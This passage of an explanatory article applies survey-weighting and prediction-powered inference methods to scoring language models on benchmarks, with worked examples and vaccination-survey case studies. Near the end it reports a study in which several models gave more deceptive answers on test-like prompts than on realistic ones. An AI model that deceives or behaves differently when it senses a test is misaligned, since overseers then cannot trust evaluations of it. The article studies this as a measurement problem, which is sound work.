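The last two rows compare the estimates with the 2012 exit poll, which is itself uncertain for small groups. For women aged 65 and over, who are among the people least likely to own an Xbox, the estimate was 49.5% and the exit poll figure was 48.5%. The estimates for some larger groups were further from the exit poll, with a difference of 7 points for white moderates.

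This is impressive for such a lopsided sample, though Wang and colleagues did the analysis after the election. They took the population shares from 2008 exit polls rather than 2012 ones so that the method could in principle have worked in real time. Those polls covered 101,638 people, fewer than the number of cells, so the shares were rough and four years out of date.

MRP makes estimates for small cells more stable, but it can't correct for respondents who differ from the other people in their cell. If the older women on Xbox had been more liberal than other older women of the same party, education and past vote, the model's estimates would have had the same bias. MRP also can't correct wrong population shares, and its estimates for empty cells depend entirely on the regression.

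The Xbox poll had another advantage that benchmarks usually lack, because the researchers could ask people about their party and their last vote, which predict their next vote very well. The closest equivalent for a benchmark item is its difficulty for older models, which is unknown for most real requests.

### Correcting cheap predictions

MRP fits its model only to graded items. Sometimes an evaluator can also easily get a guess at every item's grade, for instance from an AI judge (a language model that grades other models' answers). The difference estimator averages these guesses over all items, then corrects that average using the real grades of a random sample.

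Suppose the company runs model A on the month's 1,500 writing requests, and an AI judge accepts 60% of the answers. People then grade a random sample of 100 answers and accept 48. The judge accepted 58 of the same 100, so it was 10 points too lenient. The corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%.

In symbols, with $N$ answers, a random sample $S$ of $n$ of them, real grades $y_i$ and predictions $f_i$, the estimate is

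$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - f_i).$$

The same calculation can start from the 48% of the sample that people accepted. The judge accepted 58% of the sample and 60% of all answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate rises by 2 points to 50%.

Because the sample is random, the correction removes the judge's leniency on average, however large it is. A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise, because the precision depends on how much the judge's errors, $y_i - f_i$, vary. Suppose the judge was too lenient on 15 of the 100 answers and too strict on 5. The standard error is then 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the human grades alone. If the judge were instead too lenient on 25 answers and too strict on 15, the average correction would be the same, but the standard error would be 6.2 points,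 so the company would get a more precise estimate from the human grades alone.

Tuning solves this problem by multiplying the 2-point adjustment by a number $\lambda$, the slope of a regression of the human grades on the judge's. If the judge is useless, the slope is near zero, and the estimate is close to the one from the human grades alone.

| | Human grades alone | Judge, untuned | Judge, tuned | $\lambda$ |
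|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong on 20 of 100 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.62 |
| Judge wrong on 40 of 100 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 0.21 |

The first three columns of numbers are standard errors in percentage points. They ignore the small reduction that comes from the company having graded a fifteenth of all the answers. Tuning helps even with the better judge, because right-or-wrong predictions that are often mistaken should get less than full weight.

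### An older estimator under a new name

Machine learning researchers know this method as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical, term by term, to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The "rectifier" in PPI is the sample average of the errors $y_i - f_i$. The tuned version, PPI++, has the same formula as the generalized regression estimator in survey statistics, and its $\lambda$ corresponds to the regression slope. Calibration with the squared distance leads to the same family of estimators.

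The two methods give the same estimates, but the theory behind them differs. Survey statisticians usually treat the population as fixed, so in the example only the choice of 100 answers is random. PPI treats all 1,500 as draws from an infinite population, which adds some uncertainty about the average prediction. When there are many more predictions than grades, the two standard errors are nearly the same. The company should still decide whether it wants to know about last month's requests or about all the requests it might receive.

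Mozer also warns against using one pooled correction for groups in which the predictor makes different errors. The warning concerns experiments that compare treated and untreated people, but it applies equally to comparisons of AI models. Suppose a judge accepts 72% of the answers from both model A and model B on the company's requests, but is 10 points too lenient with A and 4 points too lenient with B. The true figures are then 62% and 68%, but a pooled correction would subtract 7 points from both and leave them tied at 65%. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because the pooled correction would still be wrong for each model. Separate corrections would solve the problem, but each would be based on fewer grades.

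Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, look for a safer way to share information between tasks with few grades. Their method uses the other tasks to learn how to convert a judge's scores into likely human grades, then corrects the result with the task's own grades. They prove that a conversion that only shifts or stretches the scores can't improve on tuned PPI in large samples, because tuning already accounts for those changes. A curved conversion can help, for example if human grades hardly change between judge scores of 1 and 6 and then rise steeply.

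The gain from these methods depends on how well the predictions track the outcome. If they explain a share $R^2$ of its variance, a sample of $n$ is about as precise as one of $n/(1-R^2)$ without predictions. The better judge above explains 38% of the variance, so 100 human grades combined with its predictions are about as precise as 161 human grades alone. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found much smaller gains for people's answers. They combined predictions with data from two large American surveys for 83 outcomes, covering opinions and health. Predictors trained on survey data improved the precision of estimated averages as much as enlarging the survey by 7% to 12% would have, and language models helped less. They stress that the method improves precision but does not make a sample representative.

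### Thirty-four task types with a tenth of the items graded

Kawano and colleagues combined prediction-powered estimates with partial pooling to estimate how well Microsoft's model phi-4 did on each of 34 task types, using 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. They had phi-4's results on every question, so they could hide 90% of them, estimate each type's average from the remaining 10% (about 27 graded questions per type), and measure the error exactly. They repeated this with 100 random samples.

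They tried three predictors of whether phi-4 would answer a question correctly. The first was whether an older model specialised in mathematics had answered it correctly, and the second was whether a small, older general model had. The third was the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. The table shows the typical errors (root mean squared errors) in percentage points.

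| Estimate for each task type | Mathematics model | Small general model | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded questions only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI, untuned | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| PPI, tuned | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned and smoothed | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Tuned and smoothed, using the five benchmarks | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Untuned PPI did worse than no predictor in the first two columns for the same reason the bad judge did above. If the predictions vary as much as the real grades, subtracting them increases the variance whenever the correlation between the two is below 0.5. The older models' answers correlated with phi-4's at only 0.31 and 0.33. Tuning reduced the slope to about a third, and PPI then no longer did worse than no predictor. The share of earlier models that were correct had a correlation of 0.61, and its best slope was close to one, so tuning made no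 difference.

The smoothing in the last two rows applies the partial pooling formula to the tuned estimates. It follows a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot devised in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Pulling all 34 types towards one overall mean, without any predictor, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. The formula implies a small change when task types differ greatly, because $\gamma$ is then close to one.

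Most of the improvement came from pulling each type's estimate towards a better guess, based on the average prediction for that type. When the prediction was the share of earlier models that answered correctly, this reduced the error from 7.2 to 6.1 points. The two older models predicted individual answers about equally well, but the small general model was better at predicting results for whole task types. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its predictions were misleading for some types. Sharing information between types from the same benchmark, as in the last row, partly corrected this, so it helped most with the mathematics model.

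An evaluator choosing among these methods won't have the hidden 90% to check them against. Kawano and colleagues therefore propose a form of cross-validation, which leaves out part of the graded sample, makes the estimates from the rest and compares them with the part left out. Because that part is small, its noise inflates the measured errors, so they subtract an estimate of the noise. They tested this on 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups. The corrected score overstated the chosen method's error by 7%, while the error from plain cross-validation was four times the true error. Using the hierarchy of groups made the best estimates slightly worse in those data, so the evaluator needs to check whether it helps.

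The guarantee for these methods does not hold when the graded items are not drawn at random. To get a score for the company, an evaluator would still have to weight each task type's estimate by that type's share of the company's requests.

### Building the weights into the estimate

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents LACE, a method that can include those shares in the estimate itself. LACE was designed to show how a model's accuracy changes with a characteristic such as difficulty. It collects several easily obtained signals for every item, including an AI judge's scores, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. Around each level of difficulty, it uses the graded items to set each signal's weight, then corrects the average grade as tuned PPI does.

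For a deployment score, every item gets its post-stratification weight. The estimate is

$$\bar{y}^{\,Q}_{L} - \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\left(\bar{\mathbf{s}}^{\,Q}_{L} - \bar{\mathbf{s}}^{\,Q}_{T}\right),$$

where $\bar{y}^{\,Q}_{L}$ is the weighted average of the real grades, $\bar{\mathbf{s}}^{\,Q}_{L}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{s}}^{\,Q}_{T}$ are the weighted averages of the signals over the graded items and over all items, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ says how much to adjust for each signal.

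The weights also affect $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, which is chosen to make the weighted score as precise as possible. An item's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight. The company's writing items have a weight of 5 and its coding items a weight of 1/3, so a writing item counts 225 times as much as a coding item in the choice of $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. This makes sense because a signal that works well for code but poorly for writing would do little to make the company's score more precise. It also means that the few graded writing items largely determine $\boldsymbol{\beta}$.

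Zhang and colleagues prove that the method works in large samples if the evaluator knows the weights exactly and the model does as well on each group in real use as in the benchmark. They present this result as theory and did not test it. Their experiments tested the accuracy profiles, using 500 items from each of eight benchmarks, with 50 to 200 of the items graded. LACE's average squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than the error from using the graded items alone, which makes the typical error about 2.4 times smaller. A version with one $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ for the whole benchmark reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.6. It is surprising that so few grades could support separate values of $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ so well. The deployment score uses a single $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, so the larger gain may not carry over to it.

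### Ratings from the wrong people

When people rate a model's answers, the raters may differ from the users as well. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, deal with two problems together. The raters and the answers they see may not match the target population, and some raters may drop out, perhaps because the content upsets them. Their method uses two models:

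1. A prediction model, $\hat{\mu}$, estimates the rating that a person with given characteristics would give an answer. One of its inputs is the rating from an AI judge told to act as such a person.
2. A weighting model, $\hat{\alpha}$, estimates how much each completed rating should count. The weight is larger for people and answers that are more common in the target population, and for those whose ratings are more often missing.

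The estimate averages the predictions over the target population and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i \in \text{target}} \hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j \in \text{source}} \hat{\alpha}_j\,(y_j - \hat{\mu}_j).$$

The source is everyone invited to rate, and $\hat{\alpha}_j$ is zero for those who did not finish.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40. Among younger users, 70% would call its answers safe, and among older users 50%, so the true figure is 60%. A company invites 80 younger and 20 older raters, and half of the older ones drop out. The plain average of the 90 ratings is about 68%.

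Each rating from a younger rater should have a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Each rating from an older rater should have a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, doubled to 5 because of the dropouts. Suppose a poor prediction model predicts 70% for everybody. Its errors average zero for the younger raters and −20 points for the older ones. The weighted correction is 10 × 5 × (−20)/100 = −10 points, which lowers the estimate from 70% to 60%. If instead the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero in both groups, so the estimate is 60% whatever the weights are. The estimate is wrong only when the predictions and the weights are both wrong.

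This property is called double robustness. In practice both models will be somewhat wrong. The theory requires the product of their errors to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size, so two fairly good models can be enough. The theory also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in the source and the target.

Dividing one estimated probability by another can produce wild weights, especially when the characteristics include the text of a conversation. Guerdan and colleagues therefore train a model to estimate the final weight directly. They compared the methods by how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average:

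| Method | Artificial data | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Tuned PPI was bound to fail because it assumes that the rated answers are a random sample. Comparing the other two rows is more useful, because it shows how much the results depend on the weights. The researchers created the mismatches and dropouts themselves, and they used GPT-5 in place of human raters for the PRISM conversations. Only DICES had ratings from people, and there even the best method's intervals did not contain the true value 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

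The same formula could combine a benchmark with ungraded real requests. Earlier, weighting by task gave model A a score of 62% when its true success rate was 74.5%, because the staff's emails were easier than the benchmark's writing items. An AI judge that reads model A's answers to the emails could detect this. If the judge were 4 points too lenient on every kind of request, it would accept 78.5% of the answers, and comparing its verdicts with the grades on the benchmark items would show that 4 points should be subtracted. The correction would fail if the judge were more lenient with short emails than with the benchmark's writing items.

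## What must be true for weighting to work

The publisher weighted the second benchmark by task and found model B ahead of model A, 77% to 68%. Suppose it then grades both models on its own requests. Their success rates on coding and maths match their benchmark scores, but the publisher's writing requests are much easier than the benchmark's writing items, and both models succeed on 85% of them. Model A's true success rate is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.7 × 85 = 85.5%, and model B's is 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.7 × 85 = 80.5%. Weighting by task led the publisher to choose the worse model, although it would have chosen the better one from the plain averages of 81% for A and 72% for B.

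The publisher had the correct task shares. But weighting made each writing item count 3.5 times, and the writing items resembled the requests least.

### Four conditions

Let $\mu_g$ be a model's true success rate on the real requests in cell $g$. Its true score is $\sum_g P_g\,\mu_g$ and its weighted score is $\sum_g P_g\,\bar{y}_g$, so weighting leaves an error of

$$\sum_g P_g\,(\bar{y}_g - \mu_g).$$

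To find the error in a model's weighted score, multiply the difference between its scores on items and requests in each cell by the cell's share of real use, then add the results. The error is 0.7 × (60 − 85) = −17.5 points for model A and 0.7 × (80 − 85) = −3.5 points for model B.

The plain average contains the same differences, multiplied by the cells' shares of the benchmark, plus an error from the wrong mix of tasks:

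| Error in points | Model A, plain | Model A, weighted | Model B, plain | Model B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mix of tasks | +0.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Unusually hard writing items | −5 | −17.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Total | −4.5 | −17.5 | −8.5 | −3.5 |

Weighting improved model B's score and made model A's much worse.

A weighted score is correct if four conditions hold. For each condition, the last column gives the error that results if only that condition fails.

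| Condition | What it means for a benchmark | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorable selection | Within each cell, the items are as hard for the model, on average, as the real requests | $\sum_g P_g\,d_g$ |
| Coverage | Every kind of request had some chance of becoming an item | $u\,(S - \mu_u)$ |
| Same measurement | A prompt leads to the same grade in the test as it would in real use | $\sum_g P_g\,e_g$ |
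| Correct control totals | The shares used for weighting are the true shares | $\sum_g (Q_g - P_g)\,\bar{y}_g$ |

Here $d_g$ is the part of $\bar{y}_g - \mu_g$ that comes from the author's choice of items, and $e_g$ is the part that comes from how the evaluator ran and graded them. For coverage, $u$ is the share of requests that belong to missing kinds, $\mu_u$ is the model's success rate on those requests, and $S$ is its weighted score on everything else. The true score is $(1-u)S + u\mu_u$, and subtracting that from $S$ gives the formula. $Q_g$ is the share the evaluator used for cell $g$. For instance, if the publisher had given writing a share of 60% and coding 30%, model A's score would have been 0.1 × 90 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 points higher.

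### Items picked for their results

Pollsters' usual methods assume that, within each cell, the people who answer resemble those who don't. Bailey (2024), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, describes two ways this assumption can fail. An unmeasured trait, such as trust in other people, may affect both whether someone answers and what they think. Or the opinion itself may affect whether they answer, as when supporters of a politician avoid pollsters. A poll that finds 40% approval could come from a population where 60% approve and approvers tend not to answer, or from one where 20% approve and approvers are keen to answer, and the pollster can't distinguish between these cases from the answers alone.

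Benchmark authors often select on the outcome deliberately. They want a hard benchmark, so they try candidate items on existing models and drop those that the models get right. This could explain the publisher's problem:

1. The author collects 1,000 ordinary writing requests and tries them on model A, which succeeds on 850 and fails on 150.
2. The author keeps all 150 failures but only 225 of the successes. Model A's success rate on these 375 items is 60%.
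3. Model B also succeeds on 850 of the 1,000 requests, but its failures only partly overlap with model A's. It succeeds on 102 of model A's 150 failures and on 198 of the 225 successes, which is 80% of the items kept.
4. A random 200 of the 375 items go into the benchmark.

The two models are equally good at writing, but model A scores 20 points lower on the benchmark because the author used it to filter the items. An evaluator should find out which models an author used for filtering and be wary of comparing them with others.

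Authors also prefer items that a program can grade, so they are more likely to include a request to list five cities in alphabetical order than one for a tactful letter. Ease of grading acts like Bailey's unmeasured trait and could make the items harder or easier than real requests.

*Advanced Topics in Weighting*, a course text, uses a thought experiment to show why weighting can magnify this kind of bias. Suppose someone uses professional basketball players to estimate how many points an average person would score in their league. Players are either very tall or extremely athletic, so the few short players are the most athletic. Weighting the sample to match the population's heights gives those short players more influence and moves the estimate further from the truth. Writing tasks in a benchmark that favours automatic grading may resemble the short players. Few writing requests can be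 graded automatically, those that can are unusual, and post-stratification gives them the largest weights.

### Meng's identity

How much selection does it take to ruin an estimate? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answers this with a formula for the error of a plain average:

$$\bar{y}_n - \bar{y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

The left side is the average outcome in a sample of $n$ minus the average outcome in the whole population of $N$. On the right, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and a variable that is 1 for members in the sample and 0 for the rest.

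The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The error equals the covariance between being in the sample and the outcome, divided by the sampled fraction $f = n/N$. That covariance is $\rho$ times the standard deviations of being in the sample, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and of the outcome, $\sigma$. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula. Because it is an identity, it holds exactly for every sample, however it was collected, as long as the recorded answers are true.

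Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a month, and its developer chooses 10,000 of them for a benchmark. A model would succeed on 80% of all requests, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.4. If the developer slightly favours requests that the model handles well, with a correlation of only 0.001 between selection and success, the score will be too high by 0.001 × 100 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 points. The usual standard error for 10,000 items is 0.4 points, so the score would be ten standard errors above the true value. A random sample of 100 requests would be about as accurate as these 10,000.

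A random draw avoids this because it keeps $\rho$ at around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.0001 here. Population size then cancels out of the formula, leaving the usual $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With any other kind of selection, nothing keeps $\rho$ that small, and the same correlation produces a larger error in a larger population.

In his own example, the 2016 American election, Meng used a large election study to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400, and would understate Trump's share by about 2.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a larger sample makes people more confident in a wrong answer. A comment quoted in the statistics blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021)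 attributes the paradox to error bars that count only sampling error.

In the formula, a larger sample reduces the error if $\rho$ stays the same, but $\rho$ usually grows with the sample. If the staff are always twice as likely to pick one kind of request as another, the mix they pick is equally skewed at any sample size, and so is the average.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with the 68,371 rated chatbot answers they used to test their validation method. People saw several answers to a prompt, rated each one and chose which to continue with. On average, they rated the chosen answers 81.7 out of 100 and the rejected ones 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen answer was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then computed averages as if the samples were random.

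When Kawano and colleagues sampled 5% of the answers, the correlation between being sampled and the rating was only 0.029 in magnitude. The reported figures imply an average rating roughly 4 points too low, which they describe as typical of an opt-in online survey panel. The bias persisted as they increased the sample, and the 95% intervals contained the truth much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference didn't help either, because it uses the sampled answers to correct the AI judge's errors, and those answers were unrepresentative. The judge's scores for chosen and rejected answers also differed by only about 5 points.

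In this case, an evaluator who had recorded people's answers could have removed the bias by weighting on them, because nothing else affected selection within a group. So whether selection is ignorable depends partly on what the evaluator knows about each item.

### Vaccination surveys in 2021

Researchers rarely know the true population average, so they can seldom measure $\rho$. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was an exception, because American states reported the doses they gave to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in *Nature* in 2021, compared those counts with three online surveys of American adults:

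| Survey | Typical size | Whom it could reach | Main weighting characteristics | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | The 81% of households with a known email address or mobile number | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
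| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who lacked internet access | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party and others | 4 points |

The two largest surveys were the least accurate. In April, a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as Facebook's survey of 250,000. By Meng's identity, a correlation of only about 0.01 between responding and the quantity measured is enough to produce an error of 17 points in a survey of that size.

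The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race. Even after weighting, people with at most a high school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But leaving out those variables can't explain all of the error, because the Household Pulse weighted on both and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted an Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender. With those weights, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, one more than with its original weights, while Facebook's survey that month overestimated it by 11. Most of the difference between those two surveys must therefore come from how they found their respondents. Neither of the big surveys weighted on party or rural residence, which were both related to vaccination. Nobody has shown how much of the error those two variables would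 explain.

The big surveys offer mixed support for the hope of some leaderboard users that rankings will be right even if the scores aren't. The rank correlation between Facebook's ordering of the states and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March but had risen to 0.78 by May. Both surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, so comparisons over time were no more reliable.

The CDC's counts were imperfect because some reports arrived late. If they were off by 5%, Facebook's error in May was between 14 and 20 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

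Studies elsewhere found similar errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59. The difference was statistically significant for 29 of them, 24 of which were too high, and the median error was 9.8 points. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey of about 25,000 people overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and one of about 2,700 people by 14. Small surveys aren't reliably more accurate, though. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two also missed the CDC's figure.

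### Reweighting the *Literary Digest*

The *Literary Digest* had the information to improve its 1936 poll, because its postcards asked how people had voted in 1932. In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer rework an analysis by the statisticians Lohr and Brick that uses those answers. Of the respondents who reported a vote in 1932, 50.7% said they had voted Republican, but Republicans won 39.7% of the actual vote. Each person who reported voting Republican therefore gets a weight of 39.7/50.7, or 0.78, and each person who reported voting Democratic gets 1.20.

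Weighting changes the predicted winner in ten states. Roosevelt then wins 26 states and 276 of the 531 electoral votes, so the poll would have called the election correctly, though he actually won 523 electoral votes. According to Runestone Academy, a publisher of online textbooks, weighting raises his predicted share of the two-party vote from 43% to 50%. The true figure was 62%, so weighting removed a little over a third of the error in his vote share.

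The rest of the error must come from respondents who differed from other people with the same 1932 vote, or who misreported that vote. For example, Democrats who had turned against Roosevelt may have been more likely to own a car or to return the card. The magazine would have needed other information about its respondents to correct for that.

### Kinds of work with no items

If a benchmark has no items for some kind of work, weighting can't reduce the resulting error, because there are no items to weight up, but the evaluator can calculate how large the error could be. Suppose the other conditions hold, so the publisher's weighted scores of 68% for model A and 77% for model B are right for coding, maths and writing, but 10% of the publisher's requests are for translation, which the benchmark lacks. Model A's success rate on translation must be between 0% and 100%, so its true score is between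 0.9 × 68 = 61.2% and 61.2 + 10 = 71.2%. Model B's is between 69.3% and 79.3%.

These ranges overlap, so model A could be the better choice, but only if it is far better at translation. Model B's advantage on the other tasks adds 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points to its overall lead, and translation could shift the difference toward model A by at most 10 points. If the missing share were 8% or less, the publisher could be sure that model B was ahead without testing any translations.

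The ranges are much less useful when a benchmark leaves out most of the work. In Slinko and colleagues' data, bug fixes and new features made up 45% of engineers' messages, so a benchmark with only those tasks would give a range 55 points wide.

Benchmark authors can also make gaps less serious by changing how they look for items. *Advanced Topics in Weighting* compares asking the ten keenest pupils in a class of 20 whether they like homework with asking the ten keenest in a school of 1,000, who will be much less typical of pupils overall. Similarly, an author who searches a million requests for the 100 easiest to grade will get less typical items than one who draws 500 at random and keeps the 100 easiest.

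### Tests that measure something else

Weighting also assumes that the recorded results are accurate. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2024) describes a 2021 Pew Research Center comparison in which some members of opt-in panels answered yes regardless of the question. Even after weighting, these answers badly distorted the estimates for certain groups, while surveys that recruited people by random sampling stayed close to government reference figures. The paper notes that most methods for correcting opt-in surveys deal only with who answers and assume that the answers are accurate.

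Benchmarks have their own false yeses. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question with four options will still be right a quarter of the time. And if an item and its answer were in the model's training data, it may succeed by recall where it would fail on a new request of the same kind. Let $m$ be the chance that a model gets credit for an item it would otherwise fail. Its score in the cell is then too high by

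$$m\,(1 - \mu_g).$$

Guessing helps weaker models more. If two models would succeed on 70% and 80% of real requests, guessing among four options raises their scores to 77.5% and 85%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Training data can distort the comparison more, because $m$ may be large for one model and zero for another. An evaluator who knows when each item was published can use the publication date as a weighting characteristic. New requests were not in the training data, so items that might have been in it get a weight of zero. This works only if each cell still has enough newer items.

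A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) started with 371 role-playing prompts that were obviously artificial. A language model rewrote each one in seven ways to sound like a real user, and the researchers kept the version that a classifier scored as most realistic. They then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models and counted deceptive answers. With the rewritten prompts, the share of deceptive answers fell by 39 percentage points for Llama 3.3, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 for Claude 4.1 Opus, and 23 each for GPT-4.1 and the larger of two open OpenAI models. The share hardly changed for the smaller OpenAI model.

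This is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that the models recognised a test. In one example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who is spreading rumours about a colleague, while in the rewritten version a user asks for advice on spreading them. Refusing to help a real person do this is a different task from playing a character who does it, and that difference alone could explain much of the drop in deception. The paper also begins by claiming that tests make models look more trustworthy than they are, but in its results the models were more deceptive in the test-like versions. Whatever caused the drop, reweighting the prompts would not have fixed the problem, because nearly all of them were artificial.

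The evaluator may also test a different system from the one people use. Suppose the publisher's staff use a chatbot on the chatbot's website, where it can search the web, but the publisher tests the same model through a developer API, where it can't. If the model succeeds on 70% of a cell's items in the test and would succeed on 80% on the website, the cell's score is 10 points too low, however closely the items resemble the staff's requests. The publisher could measure the difference by running the same prompts through both.

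### Why weight at all

An evaluator who switches to the plain average because of these failures still needs the same conditions to hold within each cell, and also needs the benchmark to have the right mix of tasks. The plain average favoured the right model for the publisher only because its errors happened to be −4.5 points for one model and −8.5 for the other, which no one could have known in advance.

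In the same example, suppose instead that real writing requests are 15 points easier than the benchmark's writing items for both models, so that model A succeeds on 75% of them and model B on 95%. The true scores are then 78.5% and 87.5%. Both weighted scores are 10.5 points too low, but they give model B the correct 9-point lead, whereas the plain average favours the wrong model. Weighting can therefore compare two models correctly even when the items are harder than real requests, as long as they are harder by the same number of points for both models.

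Weighting usually helps somewhat, as it did for the *Literary Digest* and in Pew's tests of opt-in surveys. Bailey doubts that ordinary weighting is always enough, but considers it the best method when selection is ignorable because it is more precise than the alternatives. The main argument against weighting is that it can make a bad sample seem more reliable than it is. Bradley and colleagues warn that a badly biased estimate with a narrow margin of error can do more harm than having no estimate. That seems right, but it applies at least as much to unweighted scores, and it is a reason to check the conditions before publishing either kind.

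### Checking the conditions

An evaluator can check these conditions by comparing a weighted estimate with a reference figure, meaning a trusted outside figure for the same quantity, as Bradley and colleagues did with the CDC's counts. If model A refuses 5% of its requests in the publisher's logs but the weighted benchmark estimate is 1%, at least one condition has failed. A match would be less informative, because the items could be typical in how often they lead to refusals but not in how hard they are. The evaluator also has to keep the reference figure out of the weights. Since June 2021, one American survey panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the CDC's vaccination figure, so its vaccination estimates match by design and can't serve as a test.

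Passing this check once doesn't guarantee passing it again. Chance and colleagues compared the *Literary Digest*'s estimates of the Republican vote in each state with the results. The average error was 0.3 points in 1932 and 17.4 points in 1936. They also subtracted each state's error at the previous election, which improved the 1928 estimates but overcorrected those for 1932. An evaluator who measures a benchmark's error on last year's models and subtracts it from a new model's score takes the same risk.

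An evaluator can check the weights without any outcomes by leaving out one characteristic, weighting on the rest, and seeing whether the weighted items match the target on the one left out. The Facebook survey would have failed this check on education, and the *Literary Digest* could have seen from its postcards that it had too many Republicans. Suppose the publisher weights by task and finds that 60% of its requests are under 50 words, but only 15% of the weighted items are. If the models do better on short items, the publisher should weight on length too. It should also suspect that the items differ from its requests in ways it hasn't recorded.

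Bailey proposes a check for selection that depends on the outcome. The pollster chooses some people at random and tries harder to get an answer from them. In Wisconsin in 2022, for example, New York Times pollsters offered $30 to a random group. Since chance decided who got the offer, both groups should hold the same opinions on average. If their answers differ even after weighting, the decision to respond probably depends on opinion, and the pollster can use the difference to estimate how strongly. When Bailey applied this approach to a 2019 survey, support for Trump in the Midwest came out 10 points higher than with ordinary weighting.

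Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth. Bailey's method assumes that the extra effort works equally well on people of every opinion. If the $30 had attracted mainly Trump's opponents, the method could do worse than ordinary weighting, so he recommends treating it as one diagnostic among several. Researchers who collect conversations from volunteers could similarly offer payment to a random half of them. If models succeed more often in one group's conversations than in the other's, people's willingness to share probably depends on how well the conversation went.

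The most direct check is to compare benchmark items with real requests in the same cell. The publisher could draw 100 writing requests at random, run both models on them, and have the same people grade both these answers and the benchmark answers without knowing which are which. If model A succeeds on 85 of the 100 requests, compared with 60% of the benchmark's 200 writing items, the gap is 25 points with a standard error of about 5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For model B, the gap between 85% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

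The publisher should start with writing, because it makes up 70% of real use. A 25-point gap in writing moves a model's score by 17.5 points, while the same gap in maths moves it by 2.5.

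## What weighting costs in precision, and when to collect new items

The publisher's weighted scores of 68% for model A and 77% for model B depend mainly on 200 writing items, because writing is 70% of its requests. A different set of 200 could have given noticeably different scores, so the weighted scores are less precise than the plain averages, even if the writing items are typical of the publisher's requests.

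### Kish's design effect

The usual measure of the precision lost to weighting is the design effect, which is the variance of a weighted estimate divided by the variance of an equally weighted estimate from a sample of the same size. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) credits the statistician Leslie Kish with introducing it in 1965.

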